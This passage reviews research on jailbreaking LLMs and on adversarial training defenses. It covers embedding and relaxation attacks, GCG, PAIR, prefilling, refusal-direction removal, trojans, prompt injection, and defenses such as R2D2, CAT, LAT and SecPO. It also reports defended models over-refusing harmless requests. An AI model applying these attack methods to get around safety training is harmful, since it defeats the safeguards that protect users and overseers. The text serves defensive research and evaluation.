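Suppose a model complies only with vectors within 0.2 of the point (3.3, 4.3). That point is 0.42 from "apple", so a bounded attack can find it. No token lies in that region, so the model refuses all four words. A second model complies only with vectors within 0.5 of "pear". It refuses every point in the ball around "apple", but a user who types "pear" gets the harmful answer. A third model refuses "apple" under every permitted shift but complies with "apple Tuesday". The bounded attack cannot find that weakness because it only shifts the existing vector and cannot add a second one.

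In a real model, whether the ball reaches other tokens depends on how far each token lies from its neighbors. Xhonneux and colleagues state their radii relative to the average size of an embedding, which does not give that distance. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure that allows a rough estimate: the numbers in the embedding matrix of R1-Llama, a reasoning model built on Llama, have a standard deviation of about 0.02. With 4,096 numbers per embedding, a typical vector would have a length of about 1.3, and two vectors with unrelated coordinates would lie about 1.8 apart. Radii of 0.05 to 0.1 times the average size would be about 0.06 to 0.13, so the ball would have to be 14 to 28 times wider to reach a typical other token.

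The estimate applies to unrelated tokens. Embeddings of related tokens, such as "apple" and "apples", lie closer together, and only a direct measurement would show whether the training ball around one token contains any others. If it does, those tokens are probably close variants of the original word, and swapping them in would seldom produce a jailbreak.

A model that is robust to embedding shifts inside the ball can still be robust to text attacks too. A theorem on the embedding radius gives one possible explanation, but any such protection depends on how the model behaves between and beyond its token embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues compared versions of Gemma trained against bounded shifts with different settings. The loss under the bounded attack and the loss under GCG had a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075). These figures fit a comparison of only four models, since five models with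 so high a correlation would give a much smaller p-value. The comparison also covers only losses on a target opening and a single training recipe, so it is weak evidence that a bounded attack can replace a text attack in tests of other defenses.

### Counting the attacker's choices

The difference in size between the text set and the embedding set is easiest to express in bits. One bit is a choice between two options, and a choice among $V$ tokens is worth $\log_2 V$ bits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Llama 2, each token is worth almost 15 bits, and a suffix of 20 tokens is worth 299 bits. The model's embeddings have 4,096 numbers each. If the computer stores each number in 16 bits, 20 free vectors hold

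$$20 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bits},$$

about 4,400 times as many. The count gives the number of different inputs an attacker could submit. How much control over the output those inputs provide is an experimental question.

Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, attacked small open models without safety training. Fort calls the attacked vectors activations, but the experiments change them directly after the embedding layer and set no limit on the change, so these are unbounded embedding attacks. In one demonstration on a model with 1,024 numbers per embedding, changing 25 numbers in the first token's embedding made the model complete a simple sum with the word "turtle". Changing all 1,024 made it recite 40 tokens of a poem.

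For the measurements, Fort chose a random sequence of tokens as the prompt and another random sequence as the target. The program shifted the embeddings of the first $a$ prompt tokens for 300 steps, trying to make the model continue with exactly the target. Fort then found the target length $t_{\max}$ at which the model still predicted half of the target tokens correctly. This length grew in proportion to the number of attacked vectors:

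$$t_{\max} = \kappa a.$$

In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, one attacked vector controlled about 124 output tokens and eight controlled about 910. Fort converts $\kappa$ into a cost per bit, which the paper calls the attack resistance:

$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V},$$

where $p$ is the number of bits per stored number. The numerator is the number of bits the attacker controls in one vector, and the denominator is the number of output bits that the vector fixes. A higher $\chi$ means that the attacker has to control more input for the same effect. It came to between 15 and 29 for seven of the eight models, and 49 for the other, Microsoft's Phi-1.

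Fort also ran a text attack on the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. The attack replaced the first tokens of a 40-token prompt one position at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the best one. It needed to replace about 12 tokens to force one particular output token, and about 33 to force four.

| Pythia, 70 million parameters | Embedding attack | Text attack |
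|---|---|---|
| Bits the attacker controls per position | 8,192 | 15.6 |
| Output tokens fixed per attacked position | 24.2 | 0.12 |
| Input bits needed per output bit | 21.7 | 8.3 |

An attacked embedding controls about 200 times as much output as a replaced token, but it contains 525 times as many bits, so the text attack is 2.6 times as efficient per bit. Fort's explanation is that the model learned to respond to tokens and was not trained on arbitrary vectors. Fort also suggests that the model may not use all 16 bits of each number in the embedding. If it used only about six, the two attacks would be equally efficient per bit.

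Both figures are upper limits on what an attack needs. Fort's token search fixes the token at each position before trying the next, so it can miss combinations that work only together, and a better search would need fewer tokens.

The targets were also much harder to produce than those of a jailbreak. Ten random tokens amount to 156 bits, whereas an attack needs to supply only about 11 bits to produce a ten-token compliant opening that the model already gives a probability of one in 2,600, as in the earlier invented example. At 8.3 input bits per output bit, that would take about six suffix tokens. Fort did not test chat models or refusals, and a safety-trained model may resist more strongly, so the calculation only makes it plausible that a 20-token suffix has enough possible values to overcome a refusal.

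An undefended model has no realistic chance of resisting every suffix of freely chosen embedding vectors. If eight such vectors can fix 900 tokens of output, as the measurements indicate, an attacker could write a complete harmful answer into the vectors and have the model repeat it. Fort expects adversarial training to change the attack resistance but did not measure by how much. Embedding attacks on safety defenses usually aim only at a compliant opening, however, so the harmful content after it has to come from the model.

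### What rounding loses

Most users can send a model only text, so an attacker who has found working vectors may want to convert them into tokens. The simplest method replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. In the two-dimensional example, the working vector (3.3, 4.3) rounds to "apple", and the model refuses again. Rounding loss is the part of an attack's effect that this step removes.

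Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that aims at endless reasoning instead of harmful content. They place one vector, which need not match any token, in front of a math problem and optimize it so that the model is likely to write "Wait" or "But" whenever it finishes a step, and so never settles on an answer. On 50 problems from a school mathematics benchmark, R1-Llama reached the limit of 4,000 tokens in 2% of cases without the vector and in every case with it. When they rounded the vector to the nearest token, the loss returned to about its level before the optimization.

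They tried several ways to make the attack survive rounding. In one experiment, they trained two vectors separately and tested points on the line between them. The loss was low near both ends, so each vector tolerated small changes, but after rounding the loss was high everywhere on the line. They concluded that rounding moves a vector further than it can tolerate.

They next added random noise to the vector during the optimization, so that the attack had to work for nearby vectors too. The search still converged with noise ten times as large as the spread of the model's embedding values, but rounding still undid the attack. This is probably because random noise in thousands of dimensions moves a vector only slightly in any one direction, while rounding moves it far in a specific direction, toward a token that was never part of the search.

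In a further experiment, the program rounded the vector every 300 steps and continued from there. The loss fell between roundings but jumped at each one, and the jumps did not shrink. Using other distance measures, compressing the embeddings to fewer dimensions, and using ten vectors instead of one did not solve the problem either. Finally, Zhang and colleagues replaced a rare token's embedding in the model's embedding matrix with their vector. Typing that token triggers the attack, but only in the altered copy of the model.

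Despite these failures, an ordinary token might still have the same effect. For a suffix or prefix of one token, a tester could find out by trying every token in the vocabulary. That takes about 128,000 runs per problem for R1-Llama, half the compute of a single GCG attack. With two tokens, there are 16 billion pairs to try.

### Relaxation attacks

A relaxation attack also searches among vectors, but it keeps them close enough to real tokens that rounding does less damage. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) gives each suffix position a weight for every token in the vocabulary. The weights at each position are nonnegative and add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. In the toy vocabulary, 60% "apple" and 40% "steel" would produce the vector (0.6, 4).

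At each step, the program multiplies every weight by $e^{-\eta g}$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight and $\eta$ sets the step size, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This shifts weight toward tokens that would lower the loss. One penalty in the objective grows when the largest weight at a position is small, which pushes the mixture toward a single token. After every step, the program also takes the heaviest token at each position, computes the loss of the resulting text, and keeps the best text found so far, so it does not have to rely on one rounding at the end.

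Each token is a mixture with all the weight on that token, and each mixture is a vector, so the mixtures include all the tokens but only some of the free vectors. In the toy example, the mixtures fill the four-sided figure with the tokens at its corners, and (3.3, 4.3) lies just outside it. Because every token is a mixture, a model that withstood every mixture would also withstand every text suffix of the same length, even if some free vectors could still break it. Withstanding every mixture is a weaker requirement than withstanding every embedding suffix, but no search can check all the mixtures either.

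Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, work with free vectors and add a penalty to the loss,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \|e_i - \bar e\|_2^2,$$

where $\bar e$ is the average of all the token embeddings. Without the penalty, the vectors can drift far from the region where the tokens lie. With it, they stay nearer to the center of that region, and the final rounding moves them less. The average itself need not be near any token, so the penalty keeps a vector in the right neighborhood without leading it to a particular word.

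The two teams share several members and used the same 200 requests, drawn from four collections, and the same main baselines. They counted an answer as harmful only if one model classified it as harmful and a second gave it a high enough harm score. The table shows the share of requests on which each search succeeded, always with a suffix of real tokens.

| Model | Embedding suffix from *Soft Prompt Threats*, rounded | PGD | GCG | Biswas and colleagues | Chacko and colleagues |
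|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 6% | 8.5% | 13.5% | 20.5% | 38% |
| Vicuna | 19% | 29.5% | 25.5% | 31.5% | 63% |
| Falcon | 19.5% | 25% | 47.5% | 50.5% | 54.5% |
| MPT | 20.5% | 24.5% | 43% | 45.5% | 52% |
| Mistral | 30% | 46% | 49.5% | 60% | 67% |

PGD (projected gradient descent) is an earlier relaxation attack that also works on weights over the vocabulary. Its code was not public, so Biswas and colleagues reimplemented it from the published description.

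The rounded embedding suffix did worst on every model. With the same kind of suffix left unrounded, Li and colleagues got Llama 2 to comply with 39.4% of HarmBench requests, also under two strict judges. The requests and settings differ, but a drop from about 39% unrounded to 6% rounded is consistent with a large rounding loss. The relaxation attacks recovered much of that loss. Their advantage over GCG is less certain, because teams that introduce an attack usually tune it more carefully than its rivals. GCG succeeded on 13.5% of requests to Llama 2 here and 26.3% in the tests by Li and colleagues.

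### What a failed attack leaves open

The set argument concerns whether a harmful input exists, while an attack reports only whether one search found it. Let $R_{\text{text}}$ be the share of requests that at least one text suffix of length $m$ can break, and $R_{\text{emb}}$ the share that at least one embedding suffix of that length can break. A tester cannot observe either share. What a tester obtains is an attack success rate (ASR) for one particular search, $A_{\text{text}}$ or $A_{\text{emb}}$. Apart from errors by the judge,

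$$A_{\text{text}} \le R_{\text{text}} \le R_{\text{emb}}, \qquad A_{\text{emb}} \le R_{\text{emb}}.$$

Neither $A_{\text{emb}}$ nor $R_{\text{text}}$ bounds the other. An embedding attack might succeed on 5% of requests while text suffixes succeed on 60%, if the embedding search missed most of the inputs that work. The 5% would be an upper bound for text suffixes only if the search had missed none of them.

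A search can miss many attacks that work. All five attacks in the table searched for a text suffix against Llama 2 on the same requests, and their success rates ranged from 6% to 38%. A tester who had only the rounded embedding suffix would have reported 6%, even though text suffixes can break at least 38% of requests. Embedding searches can also miss attacks. The circuit breakers defense passed one embedding test but failed under a later search.

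A failed embedding search is usually better evidence of robustness than a failed text search, because the embedding search is easier and takes less compute. Testers can strengthen this evidence by running the same search on an undefended version of the model. If the search fails there too, its failure against the defense is weak evidence.

Testers can also use the set argument to check the embedding search. A text suffix that works also works as an embedding suffix, because the model converts its tokens to embeddings. If an embedding attack scores lower than a text attack on the same requests with suffixes of the same length, its search has missed working suffixes that the text attack found. Testers can prevent this by starting the embedding search from the text suffixes that worked, which ensures that the embedding attack scores at least as high.

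## Training a defense against text, embedding or hidden-state attacks

R2D2, CAT and LAT all train the model to refuse under attacks that are optimized against it during training. Their training objectives are nearly the same, and they differ mainly in what the attack can change. R2D2 appends tokens to the request, CAT shifts the request's embeddings by a small amount, and LAT shifts hidden states inside the network.

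### One loss with three parts

Each harmful request $x$ in the training data comes with a safe answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$, which may be only the opening of a compliant reply. Xhonneux and colleagues use "Sorry, I can't do that" as the safe answer to every harmful request. A separate dataset contains ordinary requests $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$.

In each training step, the program first holds the model $f_\theta$ fixed and searches the permitted set of changes $T(x)$ for the one that makes the harmful answer most likely:

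$$\delta = \arg\min_{\delta' \in T(x)} \big[-\log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta')\big].$$

It then holds $\delta$ fixed and updates the model to lower

$$\underbrace{-\alpha_t \log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward the safe answer}} \;+\; \underbrace{\alpha_a \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away from the harmful answer}} \;-\; \underbrace{\alpha_u \log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{ordinary usefulness}},$$

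averaged over the data. The toward term falls as the refusal becomes more likely under attack, and the away term falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely under attack. The usefulness term falls as the model gets better at ordinary requests, which the program leaves unattacked. Mazeika and colleagues, who developed R2D2, added this term because models trained without it could end up refusing everything.

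Unlike the toward term, which cannot fall below 0, the away term has no lower limit. Suppose that under attack the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.5 and the harmful opening 0.01. Before weighting, the toward term is 0.7 and the away term is −4.6, and every tenfold cut in the probability of the harmful opening lowers the away term by another 2.3. In preliminary runs, Xhonneux and colleagues found that the away term tended to dominate, and that models with extreme values of it stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore set a threshold for both terms, below which further decreases hardly count. They also tried a form of the away term suggested by Mazeika and colleagues, based on the probability that the model does not give the harmful answer. With that form, they could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

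The table shows what the inner attack searches in each defense.

| Defense | What the attack changes during training | Search |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Tokens in a suffix after the request | Five GCG steps on a stored suffix |
| CAT and CAPO | Every embedding of the request, by at most $\epsilon$ | Ten signed gradient steps |
| Untargeted LAT | Hidden states in one layer, within a limit | Gradient steps away from the correct answer |
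| Targeted LAT | Hidden states in several layers, each within a limit | Gradient steps toward the harmful answer |

### R2D2: stored suffixes

Each R2D2 batch contains 224 ordinary examples and 32 harmful requests. Running GCG at its usual 500 steps on all 32 would take about 8 million passes through the model per update, or 16 billion over the 2,000 updates of training. Mazeika and colleagues avoid this by keeping a store of suffixes and improving them five steps at a time. One update changes the model only slightly, so a suffix that worked before the update is a good starting point after it. The attack then takes about 82,000 passes per update.

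Storing suffixes makes GCG practical during training, but five steps may not be enough to make a stored suffix work again once the model has learned to resist it. In that case, the model trains against weaker attacks than a tester would find by running GCG in full on the finished model.

### CAT and CAPO: a small ball around the prompt

CAT uses the same three terms but replaces the suffixes with bounded embedding shifts. Xhonneux and colleagues recompute the shifts for each example, since ten gradient steps take little compute. They use seven ordinary examples for every harmful one and train only small add-on matrices instead of all the model's weights.

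The main text of their paper gives radii of 0.05 to 0.1 times the average embedding size, but the appendix lists 0.3 for the CAT versions of Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, two small open models from Google and Microsoft. Even 0.3 would probably be too small to reach the embedding of a typical unrelated token. But the difference matters when comparing models, because a larger radius generally made them more robust and less useful.

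CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimization) drops the ordinary examples and keeps the model useful by comparing it with a copy from before the training, $f_{\theta_0}$. The program computes

$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y \mid x)}$$

and minimizes $\big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$. This objective is an adversarial version of identity preference optimization (IPO), a method for training a model to prefer one answer over another. With $\beta = 0.25$, the value used for Gemma, the target for $h$ is 2. If the original model found the refusal 500 times as likely as the harmful answer on the plain request, training aims for a ratio of about 3,700 under attack, since $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Overshooting raises the loss again, so the harmful answer's probability has no reason to keep falling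 forever, and CAPO needs no thresholds.

The copy of the original model gets the request without the attack. When Xhonneux and colleagues included the attack, training became unstable. They suspect this is because the original model's probabilities are roughly what they want on the plain request but not under attack.

### What the training costs

Xhonneux and colleagues count every forward and backward pass in each training run. The rows below for attacked examples, passes per attacked example and the ratio are calculated from their figures.

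| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Attacked examples per update | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Attacked examples in total | 64,000 | 6,240 | 23,040 |
| Total passes | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Passes per attacked example | 2,588 | 37.5 | 24 |
| R2D2's total divided by this total | 1 | 708 | 299.5 |

The paper says that R2D2 takes 299 times as much computation as CAT and CAPO. That ratio is correct for CAPO. For CAT it is 708, so the conclusion's claim of "at least 299 times" holds for both. The CAT total assumes 54 ordinary examples per batch, but the stated batch size and mix give 56, which would lower the ratio to about 699. The CAPO total leaves out the passes through the original model, and including them would lower its ratio slightly.

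CAT's advantage comes only partly from using attacks that take less compute. R2D2 used 69 times as much compute per example as CAT, but it also trained on ten times as many attacked examples. A fair comparison of the two kinds of attack would give each defense the same number of attacked examples or the same amount of compute.

Training time is also not proportional to the number of passes. On one GPU, Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds for an R2D2 update and 3.2 seconds for a CAT update, a ratio of 490. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2 took more than 700 times as many passes as a defense trained on embedding and hidden-state attacks, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours. Training on embedding or hidden-state attacks takes far less computation by any of these measures,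 but how much less depends heavily on how efficiently each team ran the GCG candidates in parallel.

One attack step may be enough when training a defense. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO using a single attack step of size $\epsilon$, the success rate of GCG fell by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 points with ten steps. The difference is four requests out of 40, which is too small to show that one step is better, but it suggests that the other nine steps add little against GCG. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests dropped slightly more with one step.

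### Tests against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR

Xhonneux and colleagues used CAT to test whether training on embedding shifts protects against real text attacks. They trained five open chat models and attacked each with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 40 HarmBench requests before and after training.

| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
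| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% |
| R2D2, after training | 0% | 0% | 60% |

(The paper's results table labels the Zephyr row CAPO, but its text reports the same PAIR figure for CAT and mentions CAPO only for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini. The text also gives R2D2 a PAIR score of 40%, against 60% in the table.)

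CAT worked well against GCG, even though its training used no suffixes or other altered text. Averaged over the five models, GCG's success rate fell from 60% to 7.5%, and AutoDAN's fell from 32% to 1.5%. CAT was much less reliable against PAIR, whose average success rate fell from 49% to 28.5%. Zephyr accounted for about three quarters of that drop. PAIR still succeeded on 16 of 40 requests against Phi-3-Mini, the same as before training, and on 31 of 40 against Mistral, down from 36.

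R2D2 had the same weakness. It blocked every GCG and AutoDAN attack, but PAIR succeeded on more than half of the requests. Training on text attacks therefore did not make the model robust to text attacks in general. R2D2 was trained only on suffix attacks, whereas PAIR rewrites the whole request.

CAPO stopped PAIR completely on Phi-3-Mini, where CAT had not helped at all. Both defenses train against the same kind of embedding shift, so the difference must come from the objective, the training data or the settings. A stronger training attack cannot be the explanation, because CAPO's listed radius for this model was smaller than CAT's (0.05 against 0.3). Differences between two defenses therefore don't always come from the kind of attack used in training.

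Xhonneux and colleagues also tried two other text attacks. The first puts 64 examples of compliant answers in the prompt before the harmful question. It succeeded on 85% of requests to the original Phi-3-Mini, 97.5% to Zephyr and 100% to Mistral, but on none after the models were trained with CAT. It still succeeded on 42.5% of requests to R2D2. The second, a published adaptive attack, succeeded on every request to Phi-3-Mini before training and on none after CAT or CAPO.

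To check whether the attacks caused these gains, they trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with the CAPO objective but without any attack. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points, or one request, for Gemma and rose by the same amount for Phi-3-Mini. Another preference method without attacks did no better. At least for this objective, the gains against GCG came from the small embedding shifts rather than from training on the plain requests.

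CAT also made the models less useful. On MT-Bench, which scores conversational answers out of 10, Gemma fell from 5.8 to 4.6 and Zephyr from 7.3 to 5.5. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by less than 4 points on every model. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with different radii and values of $\beta$. The most robust lost all their usefulness, while the weakest were slightly more useful than ordinary Gemma and less robust.

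### Refusing by sentence style

A model can score 0% under attack because it recognizes harmful requests, or because it refuses almost anything that looks like the training data. HarmBench requests are usually commands, such as "Give instructions for" or "Tell me how to". Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused both "Tell me how to build a bomb" and "Tell me a story". It answered both when they began with "Could you please".

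R2D2 answered only 17 (42.5%) of 40 harmless requests written in the command style of HarmBench, such as "Tell me about Sussex" and "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake". The Gemma, Mistral, Zephyr and Llama 2 models trained with CAT all answered at least 95%. Phi-3-Mini answered 65% after CAT and 90% after CAPO, so embedding training can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

Standard tests of usefulness had missed the problem because of the chat template, the markers around the user's message that signal a conversation. Testers normally use the template when they measure safety but omit it for MMLU, so a model that often refuses in conversation can still get a good MMLU score. When Xhonneux and colleagues put the 5,700 MMLU questions inside the template, R2D2 refused 308 and Zephyr with CAT refused 217, while the original models refused none.

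Xhonneux and colleagues also rewrote the HarmBench requests politely. R2D2 gave harmful answers to 12.5% of the polite versions, while GCG had obtained none from it. The rates for models trained with CAT ranged from 0% for Gemma and Zephyr to 15% for Mistral. The real rates may be higher, because the researchers noticed that the judge had marked several harmful answers as safe.

The comparison does not show that GCG training caused R2D2's excessive refusals, because the starting models also differed. Mazeika and colleagues built R2D2 from the base version of Mistral 7B, while Xhonneux and colleagues started from models already trained to chat. Sheshadri and colleagues applied the R2D2 method to the chat version of Llama 2. The resulting model complied with about 94% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones, similar to the other defenses they tried. Training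 on suffixes therefore does not always cause excessive refusal. The starting model and the training data probably matter at least as much.

### LAT without a target

Hidden states offer another place for the inner attack to act. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network at a chosen layer. Let $f$ be the part up to that layer and $g$ the rest. The training objective is

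$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The formula is the same as for ordinary adversarial training, except that it adds $\delta_i$ after the first few layers instead of at the input. The attack is untargeted, meaning that it tries to make the correct output $y_i$ unlikely without aiming for a particular wrong output.

Casper and colleagues wanted to protect models against problems that nobody had thought to test, rather than to stop an attacker who can edit hidden states. One example is a trojan, a hidden behavior that someone plants through a model's training data and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot include it in training. But shifting the hidden states might activate the same behavior without the trigger, because later layers respond only to the hidden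 states and not to the text that produced them.

This argument has a weakness, which Casper and colleagues partly acknowledge. Some hidden states cannot result from any input, so LAT may train the model on situations that never arise. They think this is also why LAT helps, because the training can cover states beyond those produced by the attacks developers have found. The radius and the layer determine which states it covers, and Casper and colleagues chose the layer by trying several and keeping the one that worked best.

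The experiments compare LAT with adversarial training at the input and with training under random shifts of the hidden states. They include several versions of each method, trained with different perturbation radii, and compare the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness. On an image classifier, LAT produced all of the best trade-offs. It improved the area under the trade-off curve by 68% more than input training did, both for 18 kinds of attack absent from the training and for trojans triggered by a patch on the image. For trojans triggered by natural features in the picture, the advantage was only 1.5%. In most runs, input training made the classifier more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks than it had been before.

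The text experiment bears more directly on embedding training. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize descriptions of people being injured, using shifts of either the embeddings or the hidden states at layer 3 of 24, and tested it on texts that people had written to fool such classifiers. Training with hidden-state shifts (LAT) was ahead by 1.1% on these texts and 1.0% on trojans, by the same area measure, but it did not do better at every trade-off. Moving the attack from the embeddings to an early hidden layer made little difference here, far less than the image results might suggest.

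Casper and colleagues also trained a Llama 2 chat model to stop producing undesirable text and to forget planted trojans. In some configurations, both input training and LAT made the model more susceptible to its trojan. Training a model to resist one set of changes can therefore make it more vulnerable to others, even when the training attack acts on hidden states.

### LAT with a target

Sheshadri and colleagues designed their hidden-state attack to make one harmful answer likely, as GCG and CAT do. They attacked the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. For Llama 2 they shifted it at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit on the shift at each layer. They applied the shifts only at the prompt's positions. An attack that also changed the answer's positions would act on text that differs between the harmful answer it promotes and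 the refusal the model has to learn.

The outer training resembles the three-part loss, with a toward term and an away term that train the model to refuse under attack. For Llama 2, training on ordinary conversations keeps the model useful, as in CAT. For Llama 3, Sheshadri and colleagues instead penalize any difference between the trained model's predictions and the original model's on ordinary conversations. This penalty generally worked better.

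They did not test targeted LAT alone against jailbreaks. Their full defense trains on hidden-state attacks together with embedding attacks similar to CAT's. The table gives success rates for Llama 3 8B, averaged over three training runs. "Refusal training" uses the same toward and away terms without any attack.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and hidden-state attacks |
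|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The attack in the last row combines GCG with a long prompt full of examples of compliance. The full defense had the lowest success rate, or tied for it, on every attack, but lowered the model's MMLU score by about 2.5 points. The true success rates may be even lower, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers their GPT-4o judge flagged were not harmful.

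Refusal training without any attack accounted for most of the drop in GCG's success rate, from 19.7% to 3.9%. Xhonneux and colleagues saw no such improvement on Gemma or Phi-3-Mini when they removed the attacks from CAPO. The two experiments used different models, data and objectives, so their results do not conflict, but they show that the attack's contribution has to be measured separately for each training recipe. The case for training with attacks is clearer for PAIR, whose success rate rose under refusal training alone and fell only when training included attacks.

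The Llama 3 experiment did not include a model trained on embedding attacks alone, so we can't tell from it how much adding the hidden-state attacks helped. The Llama 2 experiment did include one, and there the combined defense was the most robust on average and did as well as or better than R2D2 on all but one measure. Training took 9 times as much compute as plain refusal training, with or without the hidden-state attacks, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as much.

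Sheshadri and colleagues also tested untargeted LAT, which did about as well as targeted LAT against some jailbreaks and much worse against others. Aiming the inner attack at a harmful answer seems worthwhile when the developer knows which behavior to prevent. The researchers could still jailbreak their most robust Llama 3 model with prompts they wrote by hand, although finding them took some effort.

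### Removing the refusal direction

Someone who holds a model's weights can try to disable refusals directly, without optimizing an input for each request. The tester records the hidden states for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, then subtracts one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a refusal direction $r$. To remove it, the program replaces each hidden state $h$ with

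$$h' = h - (r^\top h)\, r,$$

which deletes the part of $h$ that points along $r$ and leaves the rest alone. If the model relies on that one component to decide whether to refuse, it stops refusing.

This attack is a natural test for LAT because it changes the same vectors as LAT's training attack. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compares LAT with embedding training and ordinary supervised safety tuning under this kind of removal. According to the paper, LAT is appealing because shifting inner representations can expose weaknesses without the specific prompts that would trigger them. The paper concludes that LAT improves how the model represents refusal.

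A better representation of refusal does not guarantee lower attack success. If training concentrates refusal in a few clear components, a tester may find it easier to estimate the refusal direction and remove it. Removing it moves each hidden state by $|r^\top h|$, which can exceed the limit on the shifts used in LAT. A model could therefore resist every shift within that limit and still lose its refusals when the whole component is removed.

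### A case where embedding training did not help

The experiments with CAT and targeted LAT favor training on vectors, but the approach does not always work. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. The safe answer $y_w$ ignores the hidden instruction and carries out the user's task rather than refusing it, and the harmful answer $y_l$ follows the hidden instruction.

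They started from MetaSecAlign, a defense trained on fixed text injections that Nasr and colleagues had broken 96% of the time. MetaSecAlign uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method closely related to the one behind CAPO. Let $x_{\text{inj}}$ be the input with the injection and $\pi_0$ the original model. Training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x_{\text{ref}})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x_{\text{ref}})}\right),$$

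where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In DPO, the reference input $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the injected input. The loss then discourages the new model from moving far from the original model's behavior under attack, which is insecure. The SecPO loss uses the clean input as the reference instead. CAPO makes the same choice when it gives the original model the request without the attack.

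Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B against text attacks from a version of PAIR that made 240 tries per example. The training took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, plus calls to commercial models. They then tested three adaptive attacks that were not used in training. These succeeded 85% to 95% of the time against a version trained on fixed injections, 24% to 32% against one trained with PAIR, and 7% to 12% against one trained with both PAIR and the SecPO loss. GCG, also not used in training, succeeded on 5.8% of tries against this last version. Training on text attacks can therefore protect against unfamiliar text attacks if the training attacks are strong and varied.

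Chen and colleagues also tested whether an embedding attack, which needs less compute, could replace the text search. They inserted ten trainable vectors into each injection, started them at the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of", and optimized them for five or ten steps to make the model give the answer that obeys the injection. Three positions for the vectors and two step counts gave six configurations, all trained with DPO on Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares them with training on fixed text injections. The last column is accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

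| Position of the vectors | Attack steps | ASR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed text injections) | None | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Random gaps in the injection | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% |
| Random gaps in the injection | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% |
| Between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| Between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% |
| End of the injection | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% |
| End of the injection | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% |

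All six configurations did much better than the undefended model, whose ASR was 98.1%, but none did as well as the fixed text injections. More attack steps lowered the ASR at every position but damaged the model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues concluded that the embedding attacks had not improved the balance between security and usefulness, and they used text attacks in all their other experiments. They noted that the attackers they were defending against can supply only text. They limited their conclusion to these six configurations, on one model and with DPO.

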